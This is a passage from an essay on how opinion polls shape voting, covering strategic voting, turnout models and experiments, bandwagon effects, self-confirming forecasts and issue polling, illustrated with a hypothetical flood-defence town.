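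The idea that voters abandon third parties is much older than these models. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger wrote in 1951 that supporters of a third party "soon realize that their votes are wasted" under plurality rule and switch to the less evil of the two main parties (quoted in Palfrey, *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law*, 1989). Duverger's law is the claim that plurality rule therefore tends to produce two-party competition.

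*Stability and Coordination in Duverger's Law* (Fey 1997) models how polls contribute to this process. Voters start out unsure how much support each candidate has, and a series of polls gradually informs them. In some equilibria all three candidates keep their votes, but only while the second and third candidates are so close that neither one's supporters have a reason to switch. Any small difference in beliefs moves voters towards one of the two-candidate equilibria, which are stable. So each poll that shows a candidate trailing can drive away some of that candidate's voters, which makes the next poll worse.

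Reyhani, Wilson and Khazaei reach a similar result with voters who differ in how much they trust the polls. In some special cases, their sequence of polls makes plurality rule behave much like instant-runoff voting, in which officials eliminate the option with the fewest first choices and transfer its ballots to the voters' next choices. Both examples fit this pattern, since eliminating C when it is last makes B the winner, and eliminating B when it is last makes A the winner by 53 to 47. Polls can give a town some of the benefits of instant-runoff voting without a change in the law, but they also bring its best-known fault, that a widely acceptable compromise can be eliminated first.

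In practice, voters may coordinate less than this. In *On the theory of strategic voting*, the economist David Myatt has voters infer support from private impressions, such as conversations and imperfectly remembered polls. A voter in this model worries that she might switch in the wrong direction. The worry grows as more people vote strategically, which weakens the incentive to join them and keeps coordination incomplete. The effect can still be large. Myatt applied the model to Britain's 1997 general election and estimated that strategic voting may have reduced the Conservatives' total by nearly 50 seats. *Strategic voting under conditions of uncertainty* also describes an agent-based simulation in which more than two parties survived under plurality rule when voters had limited information.

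Polls can have these effects even if few people vote against their favourite. *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections* (Bouton and Ogden, 2017) cites estimates that between 40% and 85% of voters are strategic, but many of them still vote for their first choice. Even if all 100 voters in the original example were strategic, only C's 25 supporters would have any reason to switch after the poll.

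### When voters know little about the candidates

Polls can also help people who don't know what the candidates stand for. The political scientists Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook showed how in *Elections with Limited Information* (1985). In their model, two candidates stand at different points on a line from left to right, and only some of the voters know where. The rest know their own views, roughly how many people are to the left of them, and which candidate is further left, perhaps because a trade union has endorsed him.

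Suppose that 60% of voters are closer to the left-hand candidate, but only one voter in five knows where the candidates stand. These informed voters favour him 60 to 40. The others begin by guessing and divide evenly, so he gets 52% in the first poll. An uninformed voter who knows that she is among the leftmost 52% now has a reason to support him. When all such voters do so, he gets 53.6% in the second poll. His share rises by smaller steps each time and is within a point of 60% by the eleventh poll. In the end, everyone votes as she would have if she had known the candidates' positions.

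On an aggregative view, this is about the best thing a poll could do, because voters' ballots come to express their policy wishes better while the wishes themselves stay the same. But it requires voters to know where they stand compared with everyone else, and political positions to fit on a single line. Still, people may come closer to it than one would expect. *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2017) mentions a laboratory study by Sinclair and Plott in which polls led subjects who were uncertain about the candidates' positions to behave as if they knew them.

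### The laboratory test of coordination

In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) tested whether polls help a divided majority. Each electorate had 14 voters. Four liked the Orange candidate best and Green second, four liked Green best and Orange second, and six liked Blue best. The experimenters paid voters according to who won, which gave them a reason to act on these preferences. If everyone voted for their favourite, Blue would win with six votes, even though the other eight voters preferred both Orange and Green to Blue.

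The subjects also knew how many voters of each type there were, so they couldn't learn anything new about preferences from a poll. The eight majority voters knew they ought to unite, but they didn't know whether to unite behind Orange or Green. Rietz explains in *Three-way Experimental Election Results* that if Orange looks strong and Green looks weak, the equilibrium is for all of the majority to vote for Orange, and the reverse is equally possible.

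Polls helped majority voters choose between their two candidates, Orange and Green. Forsythe and colleagues found that Blue, the minority's candidate, won significantly less often when the group held a poll first. The majority's choice was rather arbitrary, since the winner was usually whichever of its candidates came first on the poll and the ballot paper. Groups that voted together repeatedly could also coordinate by remembering earlier elections, and with polls Orange and Green often alternated as winners.

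This is good evidence that polls can help voters coordinate even when they contain no news about what people want. However, the setting favoured coordination, because the poll covered an entire, very small electorate, whereas a newspaper's readers see a sample. If B and C had been at 31% and 29% in a sample of 1,000, the supporters of each could reasonably have hoped that the other side would give way.

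The experiment also had no cycles, since a majority preferred both Orange and Green to Blue. In *Information and Strategic Voting*, Tyszler and Schram ran a three-option experiment under plurality rule in which majority preferences could form a cycle. They found strategic voting there too, and its extent depended partly on voters' information. When preferences form a cycle, however, there is no Condorcet winner that this information could help elect.

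### Whether strategic voting is a fault

Many people think that an election should show what voters want, and that it does so less accurately when voters abandon their favourites. Ivanković makes a version of this complaint in Justice Everywhere. He thinks that strategic voting caused by polls will usually favour strong parties over weak ones, which makes it harder for new parties to establish themselves. People who have changed their vote but not their views may then have nobody to represent them.

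The complaint has some force even when strategic voting improves the immediate result. After the original poll, B takes office with 60 votes and C has none. B's leaders may believe that 60% of the town endorses their programme, although 25 of their 60 voters mainly wanted to stop A. Donors and journalists may dismiss C, and some of C's supporters may wrongly conclude that they are nearly alone. C might have grown into a majority party over several elections if its supporters had been willing to keep voting for it through a few losses.

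The communication researcher Wolfgang Donsbach disagreed in *Who's Afraid of Election Polls?* (2001). He argued that voting with the likely result in mind is rational and violates no democratic norm, and that polls are a better basis for doing so than the rumours and party claims voters would otherwise use. C's supporters do seem entitled to prefer stopping A to registering their first choice. If registering that choice matters more to them, they can read the poll and still vote for C.

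Donsbach's argument is strongest as a defence of the individual voter. It doesn't address Ivanković's worry about thousands of voters all making the same sensible decision at every election. But hiding polls seems a poor remedy. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any reasonable voting rule leaves some opportunities for strategic voting, and without polls people would still try to take them, with worse information. For example, C's supporters might desert a candidate who could have won. Parties with private polls would also have an advantage over voters who had none.

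An aggregative theorist's judgement of this depends on what she counts as the input. If it is the ballot, as in Goodin and List's defence of plurality rule, she has no ground for complaint, because C's supporters chose to mark B and the officials counted their marks like everyone else's. If the input is the voters' full rankings, she should compare the result with those rankings. By that standard, the poll improved the result in the original example, where it changed the winner from A to B. In the other example it did not help B, and she might reasonably ask newspapers to publish second choices or head-to-head comparisons.

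She can't consistently say that a poll did harm merely because people voted differently after reading it. If preferences are fixed, the poll hasn't changed the preferences she cares about, and only the result can be better or worse. She also can't blame the poll alone when voters desert B. A plurality ballot records only one name, not the voter's full ranking, and voters who desert a trailing candidate are doing the best they can with that limit.

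She can still care about the record, because politicians will later use it to guess what people want. A poll can partly correct that record. If the newspaper's first poll put C on 25%, anyone can see afterwards that C had more support than votes. This works only if pollsters ask which option people like best as well as how they intend to vote, because late in a campaign the answers about voting will already include the strategic switches.

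### Why a poll might help the smaller side

When there are only two options, a voter gains nothing by voting for the one she likes less, but she may still stay at home. Abstention matters on an aggregative view because the result reflects only the preferences of people who vote. If a poll lowers turnout more on one side than on the other, the result may match the preferences of those who voted but not those of citizens as a whole.

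The economists Jacob Goeree and Jens Großer argued in *False Consensus Voting and Welfare Reducing Polls* that accurate polls can have this effect. In their model, voting costs everyone the same, say c in time and bus fares. A voter gains V if her side wins. Her vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie. In either case it raises her side's chance of winning by a half, from nothing to one half or from one half to certainty. If P is the probability that her vote matters in this way, she should vote when

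P × V / 2 > c

Agranov and colleagues used this model in an experiment with nine voters. Victory is worth $2 to each person on the winning side and voting costs 50 cents, so it is worthwhile to vote only if there is at least an even chance that the vote will matter. Each voter has a two-in-three chance of belonging to the more popular side, but without a poll nobody knows which side that is.

Without a poll, the two sides are in the same position, so all nine people vote with the same probability, 21% in the model. The larger side therefore usually wins.

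Suppose a poll now reveals which side is larger. If both sides kept voting at the same rate, a vote for the smaller side would be more likely to matter, because it would bring the count closer to a tie, while a vote for the larger side would move it further away. The smaller side's supporters therefore become more willing to vote, and the larger side's supporters become more inclined to rely on each other to vote. Turnout adjusts until a vote is equally valuable on both sides. Because everyone has the same cost of voting, that happens only when the two sides expect the same number of votes.

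In the example, the model predicts a turnout of 19% on the larger side and 39% on the smaller one. With about six people on one side and three on the other, each side can expect slightly more than one vote, so the two are about equally likely to win. Compared with an election without the poll, the smaller side wins more often and people spend more in total on voting, so the group's expected earnings after costs fall from $9.95 to $8.99.

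Taylor and Yildirim (2010) reached the same conclusion in *Public information and electoral bias*. The majority's option is more likely to win when voters don't know how preferences divide, but both options are equally likely to win when everyone knows. Goeree and Großer add that polls will then often seem to have predicted the wrong winner, even if they measured opinion perfectly, because voters reacted to the figures.

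### Different costs, and respondents who lie

The toss-up depends heavily on the assumption that voting costs everyone the same. Luxen (2020), in *Polls and Elections*, instead assumes that the cost varies smoothly from person to person, starting from zero. Someone who lives next to the polling station might vote even if her vote is very unlikely to change the result, while someone with a long journey would not.

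Supporters of the smaller side still turn out at a higher rate in this model, which narrows the larger side's lead but can't eliminate it. If both sides expected equal numbers of votes, a vote would be equally likely to matter on either side, and people on both sides would accept the same burden to vote. Both sides would then turn out at the same rate, and the larger side would get more votes, so the expected votes could not be equal. As the electorate grows, the probability that the majority's candidate wins approaches one, whatever the poll shows.

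Luxen applies this to the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union. Polls published on the eve of the vote put support for remaining at 51%, but 52% voted to leave. Some commentators worried that people who wanted to stay had not bothered to vote because they expected to win. In Luxen's model, such complacency couldn't have changed the result in an electorate that large.

That is reassuring only if people decide whether to vote in roughly the way the model supposes. In the model, turnout falls towards zero as the electorate grows, because a single vote hardly ever matters in a very large electorate. Agranov and colleagues cite an estimate that only about one vote in 100,000 cast in elections to the US Congress has gone to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. Yet turnout in the referendum was about 72%. Most voters must therefore have other reasons for voting,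 and we don't know that a poll affects those reasons in the same way.

Luxen also asks whether people would answer the poll honestly. If readers believe the poll, a respondent does best by making her own side look weak, because more of her allies and fewer of her opponents will then vote. Since everyone has this incentive to lie, readers who understand it will ignore the poll. In equilibrium, the poll therefore contains no information, and people vote as if nobody had published it. In an extension of the model, some respondents always tell the truth. The poll is informative if they make up more than half of the sample, although the majority still wins in a large electorate.

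Under plurality rule with three options, a poll respondent who supports C and expects people to desert whichever option is last wants C to look strong. She can help by naming C even if she intends to vote for B. Luxen mentions a model by Patrick Hummel that explains why minor-party candidates often do better in polls than in elections.

### What people did in the laboratory

Agranov and colleagues recruited 198 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, and divided them into 22 groups of nine, which held 440 elections in all. Some groups had no poll. In others, the experimenters announced which side was likely to be larger, as a perfect poll would. The remaining groups held their own poll, in which members could lie about whether and how they would vote. The predictions and results for the groups with no poll and the groups with the perfect poll were as follows.

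| Cost of voting | Poll | Predicted turnout | Observed turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | None | 61% | 55% |
| 25 cents | Perfect | Larger side 70%, smaller side 100% | Larger side 63%, smaller side 38% |
| 50 cents | None | 21% | 43% |
| 50 cents | Perfect | Larger side 19%, smaller side 39% | Larger side 52%, smaller side 27% |

Contrary to the model's prediction, people who learned from a poll that they were probably in the minority tended to stay at home, while people who learned that they were probably in the majority voted more. The initially more popular option won 74% of the time without a poll, 83% of the time when groups held their own poll, and 91% of the time with the perfect poll. Total earnings after costs didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, so the experimenters found no sign of the loss that Goeree and Großer had predicted.

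Subjects who had a poll held fairly accurate beliefs about the likely result, so mistaken beliefs don't explain this behavior. Many seem to have enjoyed voting for a winner. Agranov and colleagues could account for 78% of the decisions after they added a reward for doing so to the model and allowed for two types of people, one who cares about it a good deal and one who cares much less.

Respondents were also less devious than Luxen's model requires. In the groups that held their own polls, 82% of people said they would vote and fewer than half did, but only 6% of those who named an option then voted for the other one. People who declared a vote for the option they preferred earned an average of $1.15 per election, while those who declared a vote for the other one earned $0.98. This makes sense if voters are drawn to the likely winner, because making your own side look weak would then discourage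 your allies.

Großer and Schram (2008), in *Public Opinion Polls, Voter Turnout, and Welfare*, ran a larger experiment with 288 students in Amsterdam. Each electorate had 12 voters in two groups of between three and nine, and nearly all electorates voted 100 times. Winners received four tokens and losers one, and voting cost one token. In half of the electorates, the experimenters announced the group sizes before each vote.

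Announcing the sizes raised turnout by 28% in electorates where everyone could change sides between elections, and by 22% where half the voters had a permanent side. Voters without a permanent side accounted for all the increase. As in Los Angeles, people in the larger group were more likely to vote than people in the smaller one, and a majority of seven against five won significantly more often when voters knew the sizes. Großer and Schram compared majorities of seven, eight and nine in both kinds of electorate. Five of these six majorities did better with polls, but only two of the six minorities did.

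Polls did the most harm when the electorate was split six against six. About half of the voters then took part, and somewhat more did where some had permanent sides. The same number of voters would be pleased whichever side won, so the group as a whole paid for these votes and gained nothing. Großer and Schram found that polls lowered total earnings in these evenly split electorates, but the evidence was fairly weak statistically and came only from electorates without permanent sides. This loss may also not matter, since high turnout in a close election is wasteful only if voting has no value apart from its effect on the result.

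Klor and Winter (2007) found a similar pattern in *The Welfare Effects of Public Opinion Polls*. In closely divided electorates, polls raised turnout on the slightly larger side, which won more often, but total welfare fell. In lopsided electorates, polls raised total welfare, partly because members of the smaller side stopped spending money on an election they were likely to lose. This saves the group money but makes the minority's preferences less visible in the count.

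The main exception Agranov and colleagues mention is an experiment by Levine and Palfrey, in which the smaller side turned out slightly more. In electorates of nine, members of the smaller side voted 44% or 48% of the time, depending on its size, and members of the larger side voted 40% or 45% of the time. The cost of voting varied from person to person, as it does in Luxen's model, and each electorate kept the same division for 50 rounds, so people had longer to learn. Perhaps the smaller side gains a little when voters have time to work out the incentives. But most laboratory evidence suggests that a poll helps the larger side, and an aggregative theorist has little reason to object to that.

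### Turnout in real elections

In groups of nine or 12, a single vote often decides the result, so they are a poor guide to electorates of millions. Leonardo Bursztyn, Davide Cantoni and colleagues found better conditions in Switzerland, where most people vote by post over several weeks. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (2024), they used daily counts of the ballots that officials in the canton of Geneva received before federal referendums, which let them see how many arrived in the days just after a national poll was released.

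Turnout rose sharply after the release of a close poll compared with a lopsided one, but did not differ before the release. The effect was largest where newspapers covered the polls most, which suggests that people were responding to the figures rather than to some other sign that the vote would be close. The French study of exit polls is consistent with this, since fewer people voted when they could already learn the likely result.

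But close polls in Switzerland also raised the vote share of the side that was behind. That fits the models of Goeree and Großer and of Luxen better than it fits most of the experiments. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that the effects were large enough to reverse important referendums under plausible conditions. An aggregative theorist can't tell from this alone whether polls make the result fit citizens' preferences better or worse. If the side that was behind had more supporters among people who don't usually vote, a close poll would have brought the count closer to what the whole population wanted, but if it had fewer, the poll could have helped a minority win.

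How journalists present polls may matter as much as the figures. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes studied forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning, which can be high even when the expected lead is small. If the final result typically differs from the forecast by about 2 points, a candidate expected to get 52% of a two-way vote has about an 84% chance of winning. In one of their experiments, people who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain about the outcome than people who saw the expected share of the vote, and many confused the two figures. In another, people playing a game in which they could pay to vote for their team voted less when the forecast gave one side a very high chance of winning. Differences in the expected share of the vote had no comparable effect.

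Westwood and colleagues also examined survey data from the 2016 American presidential election, when well-known forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a high chance of winning. Democrats and independents were unusually confident that the result would be decisive, and people with that confidence were less likely to report having voted. The survey can't show that forecasts kept anyone at home, since confident people may differ from others in many ways. The experiments are better evidence, and they give newspapers a reason to print the expected vote share next to the odds.

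## Bandwagon effects and the assumption of fixed preferences

In the models of strategic voting and turnout, a poll changes whether and how people vote, but not what they want. Many people worry instead that voters come to favour an option because they have read that it is winning. Social scientists call this a bandwagon effect, and use the term underdog effect when an option gains support because a poll shows it behind.

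The worry about bandwagon effects is older than opinion polls. Until 1918, British constituencies voted on different days in a general election, and many commentators believed that the party that did well on the first day gained extra votes on later days. According to Evrenk and Sher (2015), in *Social interactions in voting behavior*, that belief led Parliament to hold all the voting on one day. But *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes a continuing dispute over whether early leaders usually widen their lead or lose some of it.

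Voters can switch to the leading option for several reasons. In the flood town, a strategic voter who switches from relocation to the wall still likes relocation best. A second voter takes the wall's lead as a sign that the engineers' plans are sound. He has changed his mind, rightly or wrongly, about how to get the dry house he wanted all along. A third voter wants the wall more simply because the town wants it. Only the third has changed what she wants, so only her case contradicts the assumption that the procedure leaves preferences unchanged.

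Learning is a borderline case. The second voter's aim stays the same, but his ranking of the schemes changes, and rankings are the only inputs to a voting rule. If an aggregative theorist says that his real preference is for a dry house and that he only infers his ranking from it, she is treating his ballot as a record of a belief about flood defences, which moves her some way towards the epistemic theory.

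### Why voters might follow a majority

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, take three mechanisms for bandwagon effects from social psychology. First, people want others to accept them, or like to feel they are on the winning side. Second, they treat a majority as evidence, assuming that so many people must know something. Third, they expect a result they dislike and ease the discomfort by coming to like it. The table separates the wish for acceptance from the enjoyment of winning because the two have different consequences for the assumption of fixed preferences.

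| Why she moves to the leader | What changes | Has her preference changed? |
|---|---|---|
| She enjoys voting for a winner | Her ballot | No, she would still rather the other option won |
| She wants to fit in | Her ballot, and perhaps her ranking | Only if she comes to want what her neighbours want |
| She takes popularity as a sign of quality | Her beliefs, and through them her ranking | Her ranking has, but her aims haven't |
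| She makes peace with the expected result | Her ranking | Yes |

An aggregative theorist can assume that preferences are fixed and still object to people voting for a candidate because they enjoy backing a winner. If many people did this, the ballots would misreport what people want, and nobody would get the better result that strategic voters at least hope for. Wanting to fit in is a weaker motive in a secret ballot, since the neighbours never see the vote. A voter who makes peace with the result changes her preference to suit it, as when she decides that she likes the wall because she can't avoid it.

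Emotions may also contribute to bandwagon effects. *How Anxiety and Enthusiasm Help Explain the Bandwagon Effect* combined two surveys of 1,064 people during Germany's 2013 election campaign with an analysis of media reports of polls. Anxiety and enthusiasm accounted for part of the link between exposure to polls and vote choice. A voter who comes to like a party because its good polls excite her hasn't necessarily learned anything about its policies.

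### Which preferences count

When a poll does change what people want, an aggregative theorist has to choose between their earlier and later preferences. If the earlier ones favour the channel and the later ones favour the wall, she can't say whether the poll did good or harm until she has chosen. Her rule that preferences count whatever the reasons behind them doesn't help, because it applies equally to both. Insisting that preferences are fixed only denies that the situation arises. She could say that the later preferences count for less because they came from a herd instinct, but she would then be judging people's reasons, which her rule excludes.

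The simplest reply, which is Horn's, is to count whatever people want on polling day. Officials can apply this rule without telling a voter that her opinion last month was more truly hers. But it gives a newspaper editor no guidance on whether to print a poll. Suppose that printing it would make enough people want the wall for the wall to win, and that the channel would win otherwise. Either way, the town gets what it wants on the day. A theorist might accept this and leave the editor to decide on other grounds, such as press freedom, but would find it harder to accept that the same reasoning excuses anything else that changes minds in time, including a forged poll. Polling day is also an arbitrary time to measure preferences if the effect wears off, since the wall will stand for decades and enthusiasm for it may last a fortnight.

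Some theorists would rather count what citizens would want if they had all the relevant information. This discounts preferences based on mistakes, such as the belief that the wall is 20 points ahead when the race is level. However, the popularity of each option is also information. A fully informed voter who likes to agree with the majority will know what the majority thinks, and this will influence her just as the poll did. If most people are like her, the town's fully informed preferences may have two stable outcomes, one in which nearly everyone wants the wall and one in which nearly everyone wants the channel.

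An aggregative theorist could exclude facts about popularity from the information that counts. She would then need to explain why wanting to agree with one's neighbours is a bad reason for a preference, although she had said that reasons don't matter. Officials also could only estimate, not count, the preferences people would have if they had only the information that counts. An actual vote would become fallible evidence of a right answer that exists independently of the vote. That position is respectable, but it is much closer to the epistemic theory than to the aggregative one.

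### Simon's self-confirming forecast

Bandwagon effects are also awkward for forecasters, because publishing a forecast can change the result. Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, showed in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) that a published forecast can still be right without relying on luck.

Suppose the town is choosing between the wall and the channel, and 55% would vote for the wall if nobody published anything. Each point by which a published forecast puts the wall above 50% adds a fifth of a point to its vote. If p is the published share, the wall's actual share is

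0.55 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5)

A forecaster who publishes 55% will be wrong, because publication raises the result to 56%. If she publishes 56.25%, the bandwagon effect adds 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25 points to the original 55%, so the wall gets 56.25% and her forecast is correct.

Simon showed that such a figure exists however voters react to the forecast, provided that their reaction is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. If the forecast is 0%, the result can't be lower, and if the forecast is 100%, the result can't be higher. Since the result never jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

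The assumption of continuity matters because voters may care mainly about who is ahead, in which case the result could jump when the forecast crosses 50%. If sympathy for the loser gives the wall 48% when the forecast puts it at 50% or more, and 52% when the forecast puts it lower, no published forecast can be right. If the jump goes the other way, so that the wall gets 52% when the forecast puts it at 50% or more and 48% otherwise, forecasts of 52% and 48% would both come true. A forecaster who knew this could choose the winner without ever being wrong. Such jumps may be plausible, since *Does Providing Polling Information Affect Citizens' Engagement and Vote Choices?* concludes that voters react too strongly to whether a party is just winning or just losing a poll.

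Simon showed that a correct forecast is possible, but not how to find it. A forecaster would have to know how voters will react to the published figure, which is usually harder to measure than how they intend to vote. She also couldn't honestly present 56.25% as a poll finding, because only 55% of the people interviewed supported the wall.

An accurate forecast can still influence the result. The self-confirming forecast is perfectly accurate, yet it moves the result by 1.25 points. In this example the movement only widens the wall's lead, but in the case with two self-confirming forecasts it decides the winner. The formula does not require anyone to change her preferences, since the extra votes could come from supporters of the wall who would otherwise have stayed at home.

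### How large the effect is

An aggregative theorist might avoid choosing between earlier and later preferences by showing that bandwagon effects are too small to matter. For a long time the evidence was too poor to tell. *How election polls shape voting behaviour* (Dahlgaard et al. 2017), drawing on a 2008 review by Sibylle Hardmeier, reports that much of the research was old and used small samples of people who were easy to recruit, and that almost all of it came from countries with a few large parties and plurality rule. The paper lists newer studies from the Netherlands, France, Austria and Germany that all found bandwagon effects, and its own large survey experiment in Denmark found one too.

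Rothschild and Malhotra tested for a bandwagon effect in support for policies. They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three proposals in a national referendum. After some unrelated questions, they gave each person a figure for public support for the proposal, picked at random between 20% and 80%, and asked again. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% increased people's stated likelihood of voting for a proposal by about 8 points on average.

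The bandwagon effect was 13.5 points for free trade agreements, 6.3 for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing of elections, but only the free trade effect was statistically significant. Free trade also divided people least along party lines, and more respondents began near the middle of the scale on that issue. People with strong initial opinions changed their views least.

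Strategic voting can't explain these results, because voters have no reason to vote strategically in a yes-or-no referendum. But the experiment can't separate people who took the figure as evidence from people who wanted to conform, and it measured their answers immediately, so the effect may have been brief. A 60-point change in the published figure changed support by eight points, or about 0.14 points for each point, somewhat less than the 0.2 in Simon's example. At that rate, the effect of ordinary polls would be modest, since reporting 55% support instead of 50% would add about two-thirds of a point.

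An experiment described on LSE EUROPP, a blog on European politics, found even less of an effect. People who saw polls of other people's opinions on issues including vaccination and refugees held much the same opinions as people who didn't. Those who saw the vaccination poll and revised their idea of what others thought did tend to move towards the majority opinion. This only hints at a bandwagon effect, since people who readily revise one belief may readily revise others.

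Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) considered the effect of polls on voting still uncertain. Because answering a survey question is very different from following a campaign, their study, *The Power of Polls?*, used simulated campaigns in ten experiments in Argentina, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They decided at random which participants could see polls, and recorded how participants voted and how much other information they looked up. A simulated campaign imitates how voters come across polls better than a survey question does, but the result has no political consequences for participants.

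### The French overseas territories

*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) studies French elections in which some voters knew the result before voting and others didn't. Until a reform took effect in 2005, French territories west of the mainland, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, voted on the same Sunday as the rest of France. Because of the time difference, many people there could still vote after French television had announced the mainland result, usually to within a fraction of a percentage point. The reform moved their vote to Saturday.

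The evidence on turnout is strong. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, turnout rose from 46% to 65% in these territories and from 55% to 64% in the eastern territories, where people had always voted before the mainland result came out. Morton and colleagues estimate from such comparisons that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 points, with a range of 6 to 18 points depending on the method. They found no significant change in parliamentary elections, in which the local seat was still undecided when people voted.

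Morton and colleagues' evidence of a bandwagon is weaker. Before the reform, the larger the leading candidate's margin on the mainland, the better that candidate tended to do in the western territories. Afterwards the relationship reversed, and they conclude that voters had been following the mainland. The comparison uses 60 results, from five territories in 12 rounds of voting, and only four of those rounds, two in 2007 and two in 2012, came after the reform. The candidate of the right led by more than 5 points in both 2007 rounds, and the candidate of the left led by less than 4 in both 2012 rounds. A left-leaning electorate in the territories could therefore have produced the reversal without any change in how people responded to polls.

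If there was a bandwagon effect, it was hardly ever strategic, because the western territories had only about 1.5% of the electorate and couldn't have changed the outcome in nearly every round. But Morton and colleagues can't tell whether voters switched to the winner or the winner's supporters were more willing to turn out, in which case nobody's preferences changed.

Evrenk and Sher tried to separate strategic voting from bandwagon voting with survey data from the 2005 British general election. About 7% of their English sample had voted for a party other than the one they preferred. They counted such a vote as strategic only if the voter thought it might affect the outcome, since someone who wants to be on the winning side needn't believe that. They put strategic voting at 4.2% and found no statistically significant bandwagon effect. Voters who thought their ballots would make no difference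 even tended to choose the expected runner-up over the expected winner.

The survey could only identify people who voted for one party while still preferring another. A voter whose preference had shifted to follow the polls would have reported voting for the party she liked best. The results therefore suggest that few people vote for a party just to enjoy backing a winner, but they can't show how many people changed their minds because of a poll.

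### Effects that cancel out

A small average effect can result from large movements in opposite directions. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) asked 1,007 Polish voters a month before the 2019 parliamentary election how they intended to vote, and afterwards how they had voted. About 8% of the sample moved from one of the smaller parties to one of the two leading ones, and about 9% moved the other way. Although about 17% of the sample switched, the leading parties' combined share fell only from 64.1% to 62.8%.

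People who did badly on a quiz about Polish politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, and people who cared more about equal shares for everyone were more likely to leave one. The need to belong predicted neither kind of switch. Lammers and colleagues infer that people join a bandwagon mainly because they assume the majority is right, and back an underdog because they think it deserves a fairer share. In two further experiments, about 400 Americans and Europeans imagined a vote between two candidates and broadly followed this pattern, but the instructions nearly suggested the answer.

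If that is right, many bandwagon voters change their beliefs about which party is good, rather than their aims. The Polish data can't prove this, because Lammers and colleagues counted every switch between large and small parties, whatever caused it. Some of those voters may have been reacting to a speech or a scandal and never looked at a poll.

The direction of the effect also varies between elections. Lammers and colleagues mention two natural experiments with opposite results. In Brazil in 2018, technical faults made some people vote after officials had announced the first results, and the leaders gained. In India, where a ban on publishing polls took effect at different times in different states, trailing parties did better where voters could see polls. Barnfield's *The Bandwagon Effect* found that American voters who saw polls with Joe Biden ahead in their state in 2020 became less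 likely to vote for him, while British voters who saw polls in 2017 with Labour's share growing became more likely to vote Labour. Perhaps people respond differently to a party that is ahead than to one that is gaining. The average of the two effects might be close to zero, which would describe neither election well.

Opposite switches within one election needn't trouble an aggregative theorist. If equal numbers of people switch each way between two options, the earlier and later preferences pick the same winner, so she doesn't have to choose between them. Opposite effects in different elections can still trouble her, because a gain for the leader in Brazil doesn't offset a loss for the leader in India.

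Even a small net effect can decide a close election. Krause and Gahn, in *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?*, report that a margin of less than 2.5 points has decided more than a quarter of parliamentary elections in the European Union since 2000. In their experiment in Germany, more people chose one of the two largest parties when a poll of a close race was shown with its margins of error. This may not be a bandwagon effect, since people who think the race is open have a strategic reason to help decide who leads the government.

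Bandwagon effects are probably too small to matter in most elections, where a point or two wouldn't change the winner, but they do matter in close ones. If a poll raises the town's support for the wall from 49% to 51%, the effect is small, but the theorist still has to say whether the majority before the poll or the one after it should get its way.

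## Polls on policy questions as a guide for government

Most public decisions never reach a ballot. In an ordinary town, the council would choose the flood defences itself, perhaps halfway through a four-year term. An issue poll in the local newspaper would be the nearest thing to a count of what residents want. The poll matters only if councillors act on it, and an aggregative theorist has good reasons to think they should.

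### The case for asking between elections

The American pollster George Gallup began publishing national issue polls in 1935. Hawbaker's *Taking ‘the pulse of democracy’* describes one of the earliest, in which 60% of respondents thought the government was spending too much on relief and recovery from the Depression. About forty newspapers printed the result.

In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), Gallup and Saul Rae argued that polls could make government answer to the public continuously. Splichal reports in *Political Institutionalisation of Public Opinion Through Polling* that Gallup saw poll results as a "mandate from the people". According to the historian Jill Lepore's *Theodore H. White Lecture on Press and Politics* (2015), Gallup said that elections came only every two years, "but we need to know the will of the people at all times".

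Elections also bundle many questions into one choice. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) quotes the British jurist James Bryce, who complained in the 1880s that an election can at best test how opinion divides between two or three parties. Bundling can badly distort the result. Suppose two parties, X and Y, disagree about flood defences, schools and parking, and each resident votes for the party she agrees with on most of these issues.

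| Share of voters | Flood defences | Schools | Parking | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 40% | X | X | X | X |

Suppose party Y wins an election by 60% to 40%, yet 60% of voters agree with party X on each of three issues: flood defences, schools and parking. If Y carries out its programme, it will go against the majority on all three. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. A poll on each issue would reveal these majorities, which can't be seen from the election result.

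Politicians sometimes misread election results. The Wilson Quarterly's *Poll Power* (2008), a defence of polling by a researcher at the Pew Research Center, notes that George W. Bush claimed to have earned "political capital" by winning re-election in 2004. He then pushed for private accounts in Social Security, the American public pension system, though most voters didn't want them.

Issue polls have another advantage, which the political scientist Sidney Verba described in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996). Between elections, politicians mainly hear from people who write letters, give money or hire lobbyists, and these people are richer and better educated than average. A random sample gives everyone the same chance of being heard. In a town of 40,000, a poll of 1,000 gives each resident one chance in 40 of being asked, whether she owns the construction firm or rents a basement by the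 river. Verba, as quoted in the Wilson Quarterly, called the sample survey "rigorously egalitarian". Polls can also expose a lobbyist's exaggerations, such as a claim by the construction firm that everybody wants a wall.

Gallup's own samples represented people unequally. According to Lepore, Black Americans made up about 10% of the population in the 1930s and 1940s but less than 2% of his respondents, because he knew that southern states prevented them from voting. That may have been sensible for predicting elections, but it meant that his "will of the people" left out many people who were denied the vote.

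### What a representative is for

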